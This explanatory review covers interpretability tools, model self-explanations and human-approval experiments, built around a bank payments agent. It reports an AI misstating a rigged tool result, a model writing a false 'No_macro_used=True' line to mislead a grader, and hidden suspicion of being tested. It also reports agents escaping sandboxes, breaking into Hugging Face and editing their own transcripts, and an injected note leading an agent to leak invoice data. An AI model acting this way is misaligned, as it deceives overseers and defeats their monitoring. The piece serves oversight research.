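An edit counts as changing the behavior if the rate moves by at least 50 percentage points, and as having no effect if it moves by at most 15. The researchers discard edits that fall in between, because small samples vary by chance. If a behavior occurs half the time, two batches of 30 responses to the same prompt will often differ by 13 points or more.

The programming function that Gemma-3-27B misread, randomNum, is an example. It picks a whole number from 0 up to one less than "max" and adds "min", so randomNum(10, 2) returns a number from 2 to 11. Gemma usually gave the range as 2 to 9. Renaming the parameters cut the mistakes from 26 in 30 responses to 1, a change of 83 points, so the claim that renaming them matters is true. If Gemma had still made the mistake 22 times after the renaming, the change would have been 13 points and the claim would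 have been false. With 16 mistakes, the change would have been 33 points, and the researchers would have dropped the case.

To test the tools, Karvonen and colleagues showed a predictor, such as Claude Opus 4.8, a transcript and a proposed edit. The predictor had to estimate the probability that the edit would change the behavior by at least 30 points. Some predictors saw only the transcript. Others could also make up to five calls to an activation oracle, an NLA or a sparse autoencoder (SAE). One call to the NLA or the SAE covered up to 32 tokens. The table gives AUROC for 1,294 claims about Gemma:

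| Predictor | Transcript only | With activation oracle | With NLA | With SAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.814 | 0.810 | 0.808 | 0.812 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.819 | 0.810 | 0.812 | 0.809 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.793 | 0.784 | 0.654 | 0.746 |

No tool helped any predictor, and two of the tools made Gemini's predictions clearly worse. The tools didn't help on a second model, Qwen3-8B, either. Predictions also didn't improve when the researchers tried more tool calls and more tokens per call, or when they had Claude Fable 5 spend a night optimizing the instructions for each tool. For short transcripts, giving the predictor the NLA's description of every token at once didn't help either.

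The predictors took the tools' output into account. For randomNum, the NLA's description included "likely generating a random integer between min and max". Karvonen and colleagues report that this helped the predictor identify the parameter names as the source of Gemma's mistake.

In another case the NLA misled the predictor. A user asked what kinds of goals streamers set on Twitch, a video site, without naming a channel. Gemma wrote a tool call for the channel "xqc", a name that appeared in the prompt only as the default value of a different tool. Changing that default stopped the behavior, so Gemma had copied the name from there. But the NLA's descriptions mentioned famous streamers, and xQc is one, so the predictor wrongly inferred that Gemma had chosen a well-known name and that the default didn't matter. A payments agent could likewise copy an account number from an unrelated document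 while the descriptions mention only a trusted supplier.

Karvonen and colleagues examined 479 true claims, in which the edit did change the behavior, to see how often the descriptions stated the cause. The NLA output that the predictor consulted stated the causal link for only 3 of them, or 0.6 percent. Searching the descriptions of every token raised this to 1.2 percent. Vaguer hints appeared for 47 percent of the true claims, but also for 30 percent of the false ones, and they added almost nothing to what the predictor could learn from the transcript.

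The tools also tended to push predictions toward "no effect". With the NLA, Opus's accuracy fell from 73 to 63 percent on edits that had an effect and rose from 74 to 81 percent on edits that had none. An employee who reacted the same way would more often miss a line in the supplier's email that had changed the payment.

These results are much worse than those from tests with planted secrets, where similar tools helped auditors. Karvonen and colleagues offer a plausible reason. A planted secret often shows up in the activations as something that appears nowhere in the prompt, so an auditor can look for whatever seems out of place. In ordinary behavior, the cause is usually already in the prompt, and it is hard to tell which part matters.

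### What the null result leaves open

CHIVE tested only tools that read activations. It excluded tools that change the prompt or the activations, because using them would come close to running the experiment that the predictor was supposed to forecast. The test therefore doesn't cover attribution by deletion, steering or attention maps. It also favoured behaviour with a clear cause that editing the prompt could remove. The highest achievable score is unknown, since some effects may be impossible to foresee without running the model.

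Most of the behaviors were simple, such as coding mistakes or odd choices in a story. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that more sophisticated behavior, such as writing code to fool a grader, may have clearer representations that suit these tools better. They also note that anyone who can run the model can get the answer to a CHIVE question directly. Interpretability tools would be most valuable for questions that running the model can't settle, such as whether an unspoken suspicion of being tested affected its behavior. But the tools' failure on simple cases, where researchers could check the answers, is not encouraging.

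One defense of NLAs is that they are better at suggesting explanations than at choosing between them. Karvonen and colleagues tested this with four cases from the original NLA research, including the switch to Russian. They gave Claude Opus 4.1 and 4.5 a description of each behavior without its cause and asked for five possible explanations. For every case, the cause the NLA had revealed was among the first three guesses in at least 6 of 10 attempts. The researchers already knew the answers when they wrote the descriptions, which may have made guessing easier. Still, an auditor could ask a language model for ideas before paying for an NLA.

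The result also matters for claims about what a model believed. "The agent considered the account number verified" is reassuring only if the agent would have held the payment when it considered the number unverified. Karvonen and colleagues recommend treating causal claims based on activation readings as suggestive evidence and, where possible, testing them by changing the prompt or the activations.

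The bank can do this for many payments. A thorough CHIVE investigation cost about $1.90 in Opus fees, excluding the cost of running the model under study. That is little compared with a transfer of €48,200. However, the employee would have to wait for the results, and an investigation can miss a cause that nobody thinks to edit.

### The model's own reasons

The agent can also explain its proposed payment in words, which takes almost no extra effort. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) tested whether such explanations help someone predict what a model will do. They gave 18 models short profiles from seven datasets and asked yes-or-no questions, such as whether a patient has heart disease or an employee is likely to quit. Each model answered and explained its answer. Five other models then predicted its answer for a similar profile that differed in one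 or two details, first without the explanation and then with it.

The researchers report the improvement as a share of the greatest improvement possible:

gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If the explanation raises accuracy from 70 to 79 percent, for example, it adds 9 of the 30 possible points, so the gain is 30 percent. The gain ranged from 11 to 37 percent across the 18 models, or 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points of accuracy.

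In roughly 5 to 15 percent of cases, depending on the model, the explanation led all five predictors to the wrong answer, which the average does not show. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 had to choose between driving straight on, which would kill four men, and swerving, which would kill four women. It drove straight on and explained that it would not take active measures when the numbers were equal. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it swerved. Similarly, a payments agent could explain that it pays every invoice that matches the supplier's records, then fail to pay one that does.

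An explanation might help predict a model's behaviour because the model has information about its own processing, or just because the explanation is a sensible account of the problem. To distinguish these possibilities, Mayne and colleagues replaced each model's explanation with one written by a different model that had given the same answer. The models' own explanations produced larger gains in all five model families, but only by 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points. Among GPT-5 models, the gain was 35.9 percent with their own explanations and 31.7 percent with those of other models, so models with no access to the one they were explaining provided nearly nine-tenths of the benefit.

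Karvonen and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B to predict how prompt edits would affect their own behavior and each other's. Neither model had an advantage in predicting itself. Llama predicted Qwen's behavior about as well as Qwen did, and the reverse was also true.

The two studies' setups differ too much to show that self-explanations work and activation readings do not. Mayne and colleagues' profiles contain a few clearly labeled details, so an explanation that names the important ones is immediately useful. In CHIVE, the cause could be a single phrase in a long conversation, and the predictor could already read the model's full response, including any reasons it gave.

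The strength of the predictor may matter too. When Karvonen and colleagues trained models to explain their own behavior, the explanations helped weak predictors but misled strong ones, because they made specific claims that were often wrong. Mayne and colleagues did not use the strongest available models as predictors, and the models they tested had no obvious incentive to hide anything. They caution that an average improvement may not be enough assurance where safety is critical.

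### Ranking the factors behind a decision

An employee may also want to know whether the urgent tone of the email mattered more than the supplier's payment history. Neither is a single word, so a heatmap is a poor way to compare them. In *LIBERTy*, Toker, Calderon and colleagues (2026) tested methods that score whole concepts. Their benchmark covers three tasks in which errors could be serious: screening job applicants, identifying a disease from a forum post, and predicting whether a nurse will experience violence at work.

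The researchers first specify how the concepts influence one another. In the job data, for example, gender affects an applicant's rating only through other concepts, such as education and work experience. GPT-4o then writes a text from a set of concept values, using a fixed template and a fictional author. When the researchers change one concept, software updates the concepts that depend on it, and GPT-4o writes a new text with the same template and author. The measured effect is the difference between the studied model's outputs for the two texts.

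Methods are scored on how often they rank effects in the right order, and random scores would get about half of the comparisons right. The best method got 74 percent right for individual texts. To estimate the effect of more work experience, for example, it looks for a similar text by a more experienced applicant and compares the model's outputs for the two. It did better on a small model trained for these tasks (88 percent) than on GPT-4o (70 percent). For overall rankings of the concepts, the best score was 85 percent, while ConceptSHAP, which is based on Shapley values, got only 41 percent.

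The benchmark also shows how a plausible explanation can mislead. In the data on nurses, age had a large effect on the risk of violence, scoring 1.15 on the researchers' scale, but GPT-4o's predictions changed by only 0.30 when a nurse's age changed. Someone who knew the data might therefore wrongly expect age to be a major factor in GPT-4o's predictions.

The method of asking a language model to rewrite a text with one concept changed got only 49 percent of the comparisons right. It had done better than matching on an earlier benchmark of restaurant reviews, where people had written the altered texts. Toker and colleagues suggest that language models are good at imitating human edits, which may not follow the causal relationships in the data. Their benchmark uses synthetic texts, and the matching method may benefit from choosing among texts produced by the same process. The benchmark doesn't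 include heatmaps or other scores for single tokens.

The bank would face the same difficulty when it tests the agent with altered documents. Replacing one account number with another is easy. Changing a new supplier into a long-standing one is harder, because past invoices, a contact name and a friendlier tone may need to change too. If they stay the same, the agent may react to an odd combination of facts, and if they all change, the employee can't tell which change affected the payment.

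## Experiments with people who must accept or reject an output

The European Union's AI Act requires people to oversee high-risk AI systems. The European Commission's *Article 14*, an online edition of the Act's rule on human oversight, lists what overseers must be able to do: understand the system's limits, monitor it for anomalies, interpret its output correctly, override or disregard that output, and stop the system. They must also be able to "remain aware" of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on an automated system's output.

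An amendment postponed providers' duties for high-risk systems, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026). The duties will apply from December 2, 2027 to uses that the Act lists as high-risk, such as hiring and credit scoring, and from August 2, 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. An agent that pays supplier invoices is probably not on the list, but the employee who approves its payments needs the same abilities.

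Article 14 mentions interpretation tools only as an example of what can help overseers, and it doesn't specify how many errors overseers should catch. A bank could warn its staff about automation bias and give them heatmaps without ever checking whether they reject more bad payments, even though people can know about a bias and still give in to it. For remote biometric identification, the article also requires, with some exceptions, that at least two competent people separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

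### What a fair test has to count

An explanation helps the bank employee if they distinguish correct payments from wrong ones better than a colleague who sees only the proposed payment. To test this, researchers have to count how often people accept correct outputs and how often they accept wrong ones. Suppose three groups of employees each review 100 correct and 100 wrong payments:

| What the employees see | Correct payments accepted | Wrong payments accepted | Right decisions |
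|---|---|---|---|
| Payment only | 60 | 30 | 130 of 200 |
| Payment and heatmap A | 70 | 40 | 130 of 200 |
| Payment and heatmap B | 65 | 15 | 150 of 200 |

A simple measure of discrimination is

discrimination = share of correct outputs accepted − share of wrong outputs accepted

Heatmap A increases trust, since employees accept 110 payments instead of 90, but discrimination stays at 30 percentage points. With heatmap B, employees accept only 80, but discrimination rises to 50 points. Employees surveyed about their trust in the agent might well rate it higher with heatmap A.

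Overall accuracy can also mislead, because wrong payments are rare in practice. If 10 out of 1,000 payments are wrong, employees who see only the payment accept 594 correct ones and reject 7 wrong ones, so they are right 60 percent of the time. With heatmap A, they accept 693 correct ones and reject 6 wrong ones, so their accuracy rises to 70 percent even though they let through one more wrong payment.

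Some studies leave out wrong outputs. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* included only cases in which the AI's advice was correct, which the paper lists as a limitation. Such a test would show heatmap A as an improvement because employees accept 10 more correct payments, but it would miss the 10 extra wrong payments they also accept.

### Heatmaps and highlighted words

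*Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) paired people with an AI that was about as accurate as they were. People and AI together did better than either alone, but adding explanations brought no further improvement. The explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's recommendation whether it was right or wrong. In two of the three tasks, people judged the tone of reviews and the explanations highlighted words, so this was an early test of token attribution, although on classifiers.

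Bansal and colleagues also point out that earlier studies found benefits from explanations only when the AI alone was more accurate than both the person and the team. In that situation, anything that makes people accept more of the AI's outputs will improve their results, even an explanation with no information. A bank with a very accurate payments agent could see the same effect and wrongly conclude that its heatmaps help employees catch errors.

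*Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a 2026 review, describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. They were right 82.5 percent of the time without AI, 87.7 percent with an AI's prediction, and 88.5 percent when they also saw a heatmap from SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over slightly altered copies of an image. The last increase, about 7 more correct readings out of 875, was not statistically significant, and practice may have contributed to it because the neurosurgeons saw the heatmaps last. The review rated only 8 of its studies, about one in six, as having a low risk of bias.

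Results were similar for skin cancer. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma*, AI support raised clinicians' average accuracy from 66.2 to 72.3 percent. Adding explanations increased their trust and confidence but did not significantly improve their accuracy. These results are averages over all cases, so they do not show whether explanations made clinicians more or less likely to follow the AI when it was wrong.

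For language models, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, report acceptance of right and wrong answers separately. They gave 192 people without medical jobs eight difficult medical questions, along with answers from OpenAI's GPT-4o mini, half of which were wrong. Participants could also follow links or search the web before deciding. One group saw only the answers, and three others also saw how uncertain the model was:

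| What participants saw with the answer | Correct answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 82.7% | 51.7% |
| One uncertainty score for the whole answer | 76.6% | 55.1% |
| A score for each reasoning step | 82.0% | 51.9% |
| Uncertain words highlighted in red | 88.6% | 57.3% |

Highlighting words raised acceptance of both correct and wrong answers by about 6 points, so the gap between the two acceptance rates hardly changed, from 31.0 to 31.3 points. The overall increase in acceptance was statistically significant, but overall accuracy did not differ significantly between the four groups.

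The red shading marked improbable words in the answer rather than influential words in the prompt, so this was not a test of token attribution. But the two displays look much alike, so people may well react to them in similar ways. Pointing out uncertainty made people more trusting, possibly because language models are often overconfident, and a wrong answer with little red in it could look as if it had passed a check.

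Participants who saw scores for the reasoning steps searched the web for 25 percent of the questions, compared with 34 percent in the group that saw only the answers. They ran searches on 34 percent of the wrong answers but only 16 percent of the correct ones, so the searches they skipped seem to have been mostly unnecessary. The scores would save the bank employee time, but they did not lead to more correct decisions.

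Kotowski, Wilczyński and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Explainable and Secure AI for Space Mission Operations*, present a tool they built for the European Space Agency to help users check a language model's summaries of mission reports. It uses attention weights and deletion tests to find the source passages that mattered most for each point, three by default, so that users can compare them with the summary. The developers collected feedback in workshops but did not measure whether users caught more errors. Cheng, Zouhar and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Large Language Model Behaviors through Interactive Counterfactual Generation and Analysis*, combined attribution scores with altered prompts and had practitioners evaluate the system's usability, but people can find a tool easy to use and still accept a wrong output.

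There is even less evidence about how people use latent-space mapping. Most tests of natural language autoencoders and activation oracles have used AI models to read the descriptions these methods produce. An employee deciding whether to approve a single payment may use the same description very differently.

### Written reasons and sources

An employee is more likely to see reasons in plain English than a heatmap. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, tested such reasons with 308 people. Each person answered eight factual questions with help from a made-up chatbot called Theta, which was right half the time. The researchers varied whether its answers came with an explanation, with links to sources, or with both:

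| What participants saw | Correct answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| Answer and explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Answer and sources | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| Answer, explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% |

The researchers had chosen questions that most people get wrong, such as whether skin or lungs contain a higher percentage of water, so people who saw only the answer accepted wrong answers more often than correct ones. People who also saw an explanation accepted both wrong and correct answers more often. The increase was larger for correct answers, so they made slightly more right decisions overall. However, an operator whose main job is to stop bad actions would still have let more of them through.

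Sources were the only addition that both raised acceptance of correct answers and clearly lowered acceptance of wrong ones. When an answer had both sources and an explanation, acceptance of wrong answers rose from 68.2 to 76.9 percent. A fluent explanation may make people feel they don't need to check the source.

Most participants, 189 of the 308, never opened a link. When the chatbot was wrong, people who opened one answered correctly 37 percent of the time, compared with 24 percent for those who had links but did not open them. Part of this difference may be because careful people open more links. The sources were also real and mostly accurate, which is not always true of those a chatbot supplies. The bank's equivalent would be to show the account number from its own supplier records next to the one in the payment, so that the employee does not have to open anything.

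An explanation can also reveal an error if it contradicts itself. One of Theta's explanations included the statement that more than two-thirds of South America's population lives in Brazil, but its figures were 213 million out of 430 million, or about half. People accepted wrong answers 69.7 percent of the time when the explanation contradicted itself and 83.3 percent of the time when it did not. The contradictory explanations came from only three questions, so the questions may account for some of the difference.

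Kim and colleagues got these explanations by asking ChatGPT to justify each answer, right or wrong, and did not claim that the explanations described how a model reached its answer. But in a smaller study, in which 16 people thought aloud while using ChatGPT, nine took its responses as an at least partly faithful account of how it had reached its answers. A bank employee could make the same mistake with the reasons an agent writes next to a payment.

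### Plans and approval prompts

These experiments tested answers to questions, but an operator has to decide whether an action should go ahead. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), people supervised a simulated assistant through a day of email, travel and shopping. Of its 18 actions, 11 were necessary for the assigned tasks and 7 went beyond them, such as reading private messages or buying an airport lounge pass.

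One group of 34 people had to approve or reject each action after reading a plain description of it, without any explanation. They approved 94 percent of the necessary actions, but also 40 percent of those that went beyond the task. They spent an average of about eight seconds on each action. The approvals of actions beyond the task may not all have been mistakes. For example, 88 percent of the group let the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight, and some may have been glad of the extra help. But 35 percent let it read private messages.

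Fewer prompts did not make people more careful. In another group, an AI model approved 8 harmless actions automatically and passed the other 10 to the user. These users approved 46 percent of the actions that went beyond the task. A third group could set rules in advance for spending, sending, deleting and reading private information, but chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules. When the assistant then asked about an action that went beyond the task, they approved it 67 percent of the time. People in all three groups said they felt in control.

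A written plan gives the operator more to judge than a description of a single action. In *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025), 248 people worked with an agent based on GPT-3.5 Turbo, now an old model, on six tasks such as paying a credit card bill and booking a flight. The plans were correct for three tasks and flawed for the other three. About half of the participants could not edit the plans, and they trusted flawed and correct plans equally often, 87 percent of the time.

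That comparison slightly understates how well people judged the plans, because some flawed plans still worked. In the credit card task, the agent usually did the right thing anyway. The currency task is a clearer case of misplaced trust. The user wanted to buy 10,000 euros and sell 5,000 dollars, but the plan put both transactions in one step, and the agent could perform only one action per step. The agent never completed the task from this plan, yet 84 percent of the people who could not edit the plan trusted it.

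Letting people edit the plans had mixed results. The success rate on the currency task rose from zero to about 12 percent, but some people damaged correct plans. Having people approve each step during execution helped most on the task about a trip to Japan, where the agent tended to choose an itinerary that did not match the request. Success on that task rose from about 5 to 22 percent. Every participant saw a plan, so the experiment can't show whether people would have trusted the agent less without one.

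*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) reports the most encouraging results. In its main example, a user asks an agent to send an auditor only the totals from a set of supplier invoices. A malicious note among the documents leads the agent to copy the full invoice data into a file. The agent then asks for permission to send that file to the auditor. The recipient and the tool are allowed, so nothing in the request itself looks wrong.

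The researchers assigned 80 volunteers to four versions of the approval screen. Each volunteer reviewed six safe and six unsafe requests:

| What the screen showed | Safe requests approved | Unsafe requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 91.7% | 55.0% | 16.3 s |
| The exact values in the tool call as well | 90.0% | 43.3% | 23.4 s |
| Also the user's original instructions and a log of earlier steps | 87.5% | 32.5% | 38.6 s |
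| The same facts, arranged around the consequence | 85.8% | 24.2% | 33.2 s |

Discrimination rose from 37 points with the short description to 62 points with the final screen. That screen connects the earlier steps to the request in one statement. In the example, the statement is that the attachment came from the full invoice rows and would now go to the auditor. The volunteer decides whether this breaks the user's instructions. The facts on the screen come from a separate program that records what the agent does, not from the agent's stated reasons, an attention map or the model's activations.

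Most of the improvement came from showing people more facts. After adjustment, the final screen lowered unsafe approvals by 7.9 percentage points compared with the plain log, but this advantage is uncertain because the 95 percent interval runs from a reduction of 19.7 points to an increase of 3.8. For violations that depended on a chain of several steps, volunteers approved 7 of 30 unsafe requests with each screen. Hossain and colleagues warn that a confident but incorrect summary could cause automation bias, but they did not test this.

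More information can also make people overconfident. Hossain and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues in which a new display of an agent's steps helped people find errors faster but gave them false confidence. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people oversaw agents on several tasks. They ran tests and inspected outputs, but often missed the one check that would have exposed a hidden defect. They were about equally confident on every task, although the share of defects they found varied widely. The bank employee could likewise read the invoice, the email and the agent's reasons carefully, feel sure about the payment, and never look up the supplier's account number.

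### When checking is cheap

Explanations can help people avoid relying too much on AI. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos et al. (2022) argue that people weigh the effort of checking an answer against the benefit of getting it right. They tested this by having people solve mazes with an AI that suggested a way out. When the task was hard to do without an explanation, people who saw one used it and accepted fewer wrong suggestions than people who saw only the AI's prediction. When the researchers made the explanations harder to understand, people relied on the AI too much again. A bonus for correct answers also reduced overreliance.

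This helps explain why the results differ so much. A link to a source or a statement of what a file contains makes it easier to check the output against something else. A red patch on a brain scan shows a surgeon where to look, but the surgeon still has to decide whether there is a tumor. In the sense used in the maze experiments, an explanation for a payment would let the employee verify the account number in a few seconds.

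A heatmap could still help employees find text to check. Suppose the supplier's documents run to 40 pages and one sentence announces new bank details. If the heatmap highlights that sentence, the employee can read it and call the supplier on a known number. The heatmap does not have to be perfectly faithful, because the employee relies on the sentence and the call. Some of Villavicencio and colleagues' participants described the highlighted words as a guide to what needed checking. But employees might stop reading the other pages, and then a heatmap that fails to highlight the sentence could be worse than having no heatmap.

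Explanations that show how a different input would change the output are also promising, though most of the evidence concerns how well people understand them. The medical imaging review describes a randomized experiment with 118 people, none of them medical experts, in which such explanations did better than two kinds of heatmap on understanding, trust and satisfaction. In *Counterfactual explanations with varying parameter control*, Kölmel, Becker and colleagues compared three versions of these explanations with 64 non-experts. People who could choose which inputs to vary, and how much weight each had, did not understand the model better than people with a fixed version, and they found the task more demanding and frustrating. Participants did not have to accept or reject anything, but the result suggests that the bank should have software, not the employee, choose which changes to test.

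None of these experiments reproduces an ordinary day at the bank. In those by Villavicencio, Kim and Hossain and their colleagues, half of the outputs were wrong, so participants had good reason to stay alert. An employee who sees one fraudulent payment in a thousand may get used to clicking "approve". The bank could run its own trial, but it would need a lot of wrong payments. For a standard test with an 80 percent chance of detecting a real difference, the number of wrong payments each group must review is roughly

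n = 7.85 × [p(1 − p) + q(1 − q)] / (p − q)²

where p and q are the shares of wrong payments that the two groups accept. To detect a fall from 40 to 30 percent, each group would have to review about 350 wrong payments, and more if each employee reviews many of them, because one person's decisions tend to be alike. Hossain and colleagues would have needed about 460 unsafe requests per screen to confirm the difference between their last two screens, and they had 120.

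If one payment in a thousand is wrong, each group would have to review 350,000 real payments to see 350 wrong ones. The bank would therefore have to add forged invoices to the normal queue and block the transfers after the employee decides. If it adds too many, employees will start to expect them, and the trial will show how people behave when they are looking for fraud.

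## Reports from audits, live monitoring and regulated sectors

AI companies read activations to investigate their own models, before release and in live use. Their reports show what the techniques can reveal outside experiments, but are weak evidence of how often the techniques work, because a company chooses which cases to publish and has little reason to report a reading of the activations that did not help its investigators. In the best-documented cases, Anthropic built the model and the tools and also judged the results.

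### A tool that returned the wrong number

Anthropic audited Claude Opus 4.6 before releasing it. Automated tests showed that the model sometimes ignored a tool's output when the output was wrong or surprising. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues examined one such case with a natural language autoencoder (NLA). A user asked Opus to solve an arithmetic problem with a code tool, which the testers had rigged to return 492 instead of the correct answer, 491. Opus told the user 491 and didn't mention that the tool had returned 492. Its instructions described tool outputs as hidden from the user for security reasons, but also required it to report results accurately.

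The NLA's descriptions suggested that Opus had worked out 491 in advance and later used that answer instead of the tool's. References to deception appeared only at the token where Opus misreported the result. The researchers concluded that Opus had registered the mismatch as it wrote, not that it had planned to deceive the user.

The researchers then checked the NLA descriptions with attribution graphs, which trace how features influence one another. Features for "ends with 91" were active while Opus was still reading the problem. Its final answer drew on both the stored answer and the tool's result, but more strongly on the stored answer. This is good evidence for the account of where 491 came from. The conclusion about deception has less support, because it depends on what the NLA descriptions omitted at the earlier tokens, and these descriptions often omit things that the activations contain.

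The researchers did all of this after Opus had replied, but some of the evidence existed earlier. The stored answer was in the activations before the tool ran, while the first reference to deception appeared at the same time as the wrong report.

Suppose the payments agent looks up the tile supplier's record, finds a different account number and pays the account on the invoice anyway. A monitor that watches for deception might react only when the agent writes the number in its tool call. The bank's software could still hold the transfer then, but it could also catch the problem without access to activations by comparing the number in the record with the number in the call.

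### Replies in the wrong language

The early version of Opus 4.6 that answered some English prompts in Russian also switched to Chinese, Korean, Arabic and Spanish. The researchers took one transcript for each of these five languages and counted the language names in the NLA's descriptions. The language of the eventual reply came up persistently, starting well before Opus began writing in it, and other foreign languages hardly came up, so the NLA was not just mentioning languages at random.

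In the Russian case, the word "vodka" in the prompt did not explain why Opus replied in Russian. The descriptions mentioned Russian before that word appeared, and Opus still replied in Russian when the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne". The later discovery of training examples with translated prompts and untranslated answers suggests that the training data caused the problem. An even stronger test would be to retrain the model without those examples and see whether the problem disappears.

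In this case, the warning sign appeared before the model acted. But a live monitor could have used it only if someone had already decided that a mention of Russian in an English conversation was a reason to stop. The investigators could work backward from a plainly wrong reply, which an employee reviewing a pending payment can't do.

In another case, Opus 4.6 sometimes kept giving a wrong answer, such as 48, even though its own written calculations repeatedly came to 24. Anthropic already suspected that the model had memorized math problems with wrong answers, and used the NLA to investigate.

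### A false statement in a script

Anthropic also used an NLA in its audit of Claude Mythos Preview. In one training transcript, the model was told to complete a task without macros (stored shortcuts for a series of commands). It used one anyway and put the line "No_macro_used=True" at the top of its script. The model wrote nothing about a grader, but the NLA's descriptions contained reasoning about a presumed grader and described the line as a way to mislead it.

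Anyone who reads the script can confirm that the line is false, but the motive is harder to confirm. In the related experiment, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that a hidden reward for even numbers changed the answers of a different model, Opus 4.6, in a toy setting. This shows that a Claude model can respond to a reward without mentioning it, but not why Mythos Preview wrote that line. Mythos Preview might have written the line first, intending to avoid macros, and then failed to correct it.

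A more direct check would be to run the task many times and, in half of the runs, tell the model that a program will search the script for macros. If the line is there to fool a grader, it should appear less often in those runs, because it would no longer work.

The operator may not need to know whether the agent was deceptive or careless. The payments agent could add "supplier_verified: true" to its tool call without having looked anything up. The bank's software can check the log for a lookup before it releases the payment, and stop the payment if there isn't one.

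### Unspoken suspicion of a test

A model that recognizes a safety test may behave better in the test than in real use. One of Anthropic's tests checks whether Opus 4.6 will blackmail an engineer after learning that he is going to shut it down and is having an affair. In one transcript, Opus did not blackmail him and never mentioned a test in its written reasoning, but an NLA description included the words "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

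To measure how common this is, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues picked 50 random tokens from each response and had the NLA describe the activation at each one. An AI grader then checked the descriptions for references to a test and flagged the whole transcript if it found even one. Two of the researchers graded 186 descriptions by hand and agreed with the grader on 97 percent of them. The grader flagged more than 5 percent of transcripts on 10 of 16 evaluations. On 7 of those 10, Opus never wrote that it suspected a test.

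The researchers compared these figures with real use. Among 50 of Anthropic's own coding sessions with Claude, the method flagged two (4 percent), and both were conversations about designing evaluations. A monitor for suspected fraud could similarly flag an email about fraud training by mistake. Fifty sessions are also too few to set a firm baseline. The 95 percent interval for the true rate runs from about 0.5 to 14 percent, so an evaluation with a rate slightly above 5 percent may not differ from ordinary use.

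The rule that one reference is enough matters too. If the NLA and the grader together produced a false reference at one token in 1,000, and these errors were independent, the chance of at least one among 50 tokens would be

1 − 0.999⁵⁰ ≈ 4.9 percent

With one false reference in 100 tokens, the method would flag 39 percent of transcripts by mistake.

Nobody can check these readings against what Opus believed, so the researchers changed things that should affect its suspicion and tested whether the flags changed too. Besides steering the activations, they had Claude rewrite the prompts of 11 evaluations to look more realistic. For example, a chemistry exam question became a message from someone who had just measured a compound in the lab. The share of flagged transcripts fell or stayed the same on all 11, though several of the differences were small enough that they could be due to chance.

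Šekrst and Geld suspect that the model's internal state responds only to how artificial a prompt looks. Realistic prompts do little to address this concern, because removing the exam format would also weaken such a state.

The method can also miss suspicion that the model openly expresses. On the blackmail test, it flagged fewer transcripts than simply reading Opus's written reasoning did. The relevant passage was a small part of a response several thousand tokens long, so a sample of 50 random tokens often missed it, and even the descriptions of neighboring tokens didn't mention a test. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend using the measure to compare evaluations, not to estimate how strongly the model believes anything.

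Other models write more often that they suspect they are being tested. *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026), an article in the Brazilian business magazine Exame, describes a study in which OpenAI looked for such statements from six of its models. In one test, the models wrote that they suspected an evaluation in 57 to 83.7 percent of attempts. In the real sessions OpenAI examined from its coding agent, Codex, the range was 4.6 to 23.5 percent. The real sessions matter to operators because an agent that mistakes a real payment for a test may take risks it would otherwise avoid.

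### Investigating an incident afterward

In July 2026, AI agents running a cybersecurity benchmark at OpenAI escaped their sandboxes, the closed environments meant to contain them, and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Investigators from METR and Redwood Research, two organizations that study AI risk, spent six days at OpenAI to work out what happened.

Henry (2026) notes in *Unread, Not Unreadable*, a post on his personal blog, that the investigators worked almost entirely from text. They had about 1,300 transcripts, the agents' written reasoning and a message board. METR also reported that it could not query the main model involved, and that OpenAI had said its own researchers couldn't either.

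The transcripts were not fully reliable. The agents believed a scorer would read them and had researched ways to edit or delete them. METR found small alterations in about 7 percent of the transcripts it evaluated and could not rule out that it had missed more skillful edits. An agent would find it harder to falsify an activation record by editing a text file, which is an argument for keeping one.

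Henry concludes that nobody read the model's internals, though they may have been readable. That is fair, but the incident doesn't show that reading activations would have helped. He quotes Google DeepMind's interpretability team, which wrote in December 2025 that most existing techniques struggle with large models, complex environments and long reasoning. OpenAI says the monitor it now uses on written reasoning, which was not running at the time, would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. OpenAI is assessing its own product, but if it is right, a tool that needs fewer resources would have been enough.

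To investigate a bad payment, a bank needs the exact prompt, the tool results and the model version as well as the agent's account. It should store these records, preferably where the agent can't change them. If the model is closed, the provider must also keep that version available. Otherwise nobody can later rerun the agent with a different email or read the model's activations.

### Monitors that run while the model works

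Investigations like these are one reason Anthropic's interpretability team changed its priorities. Lindsey writes that they often depend on what a model was "thinking" when it acted. He also cites OpenAI's finding that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than that of the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic now runs production monitors that build on tools for turning activations into text, but Lindsey says the team doesn't yet consider these tools reliable enough to be a primary line of defense.

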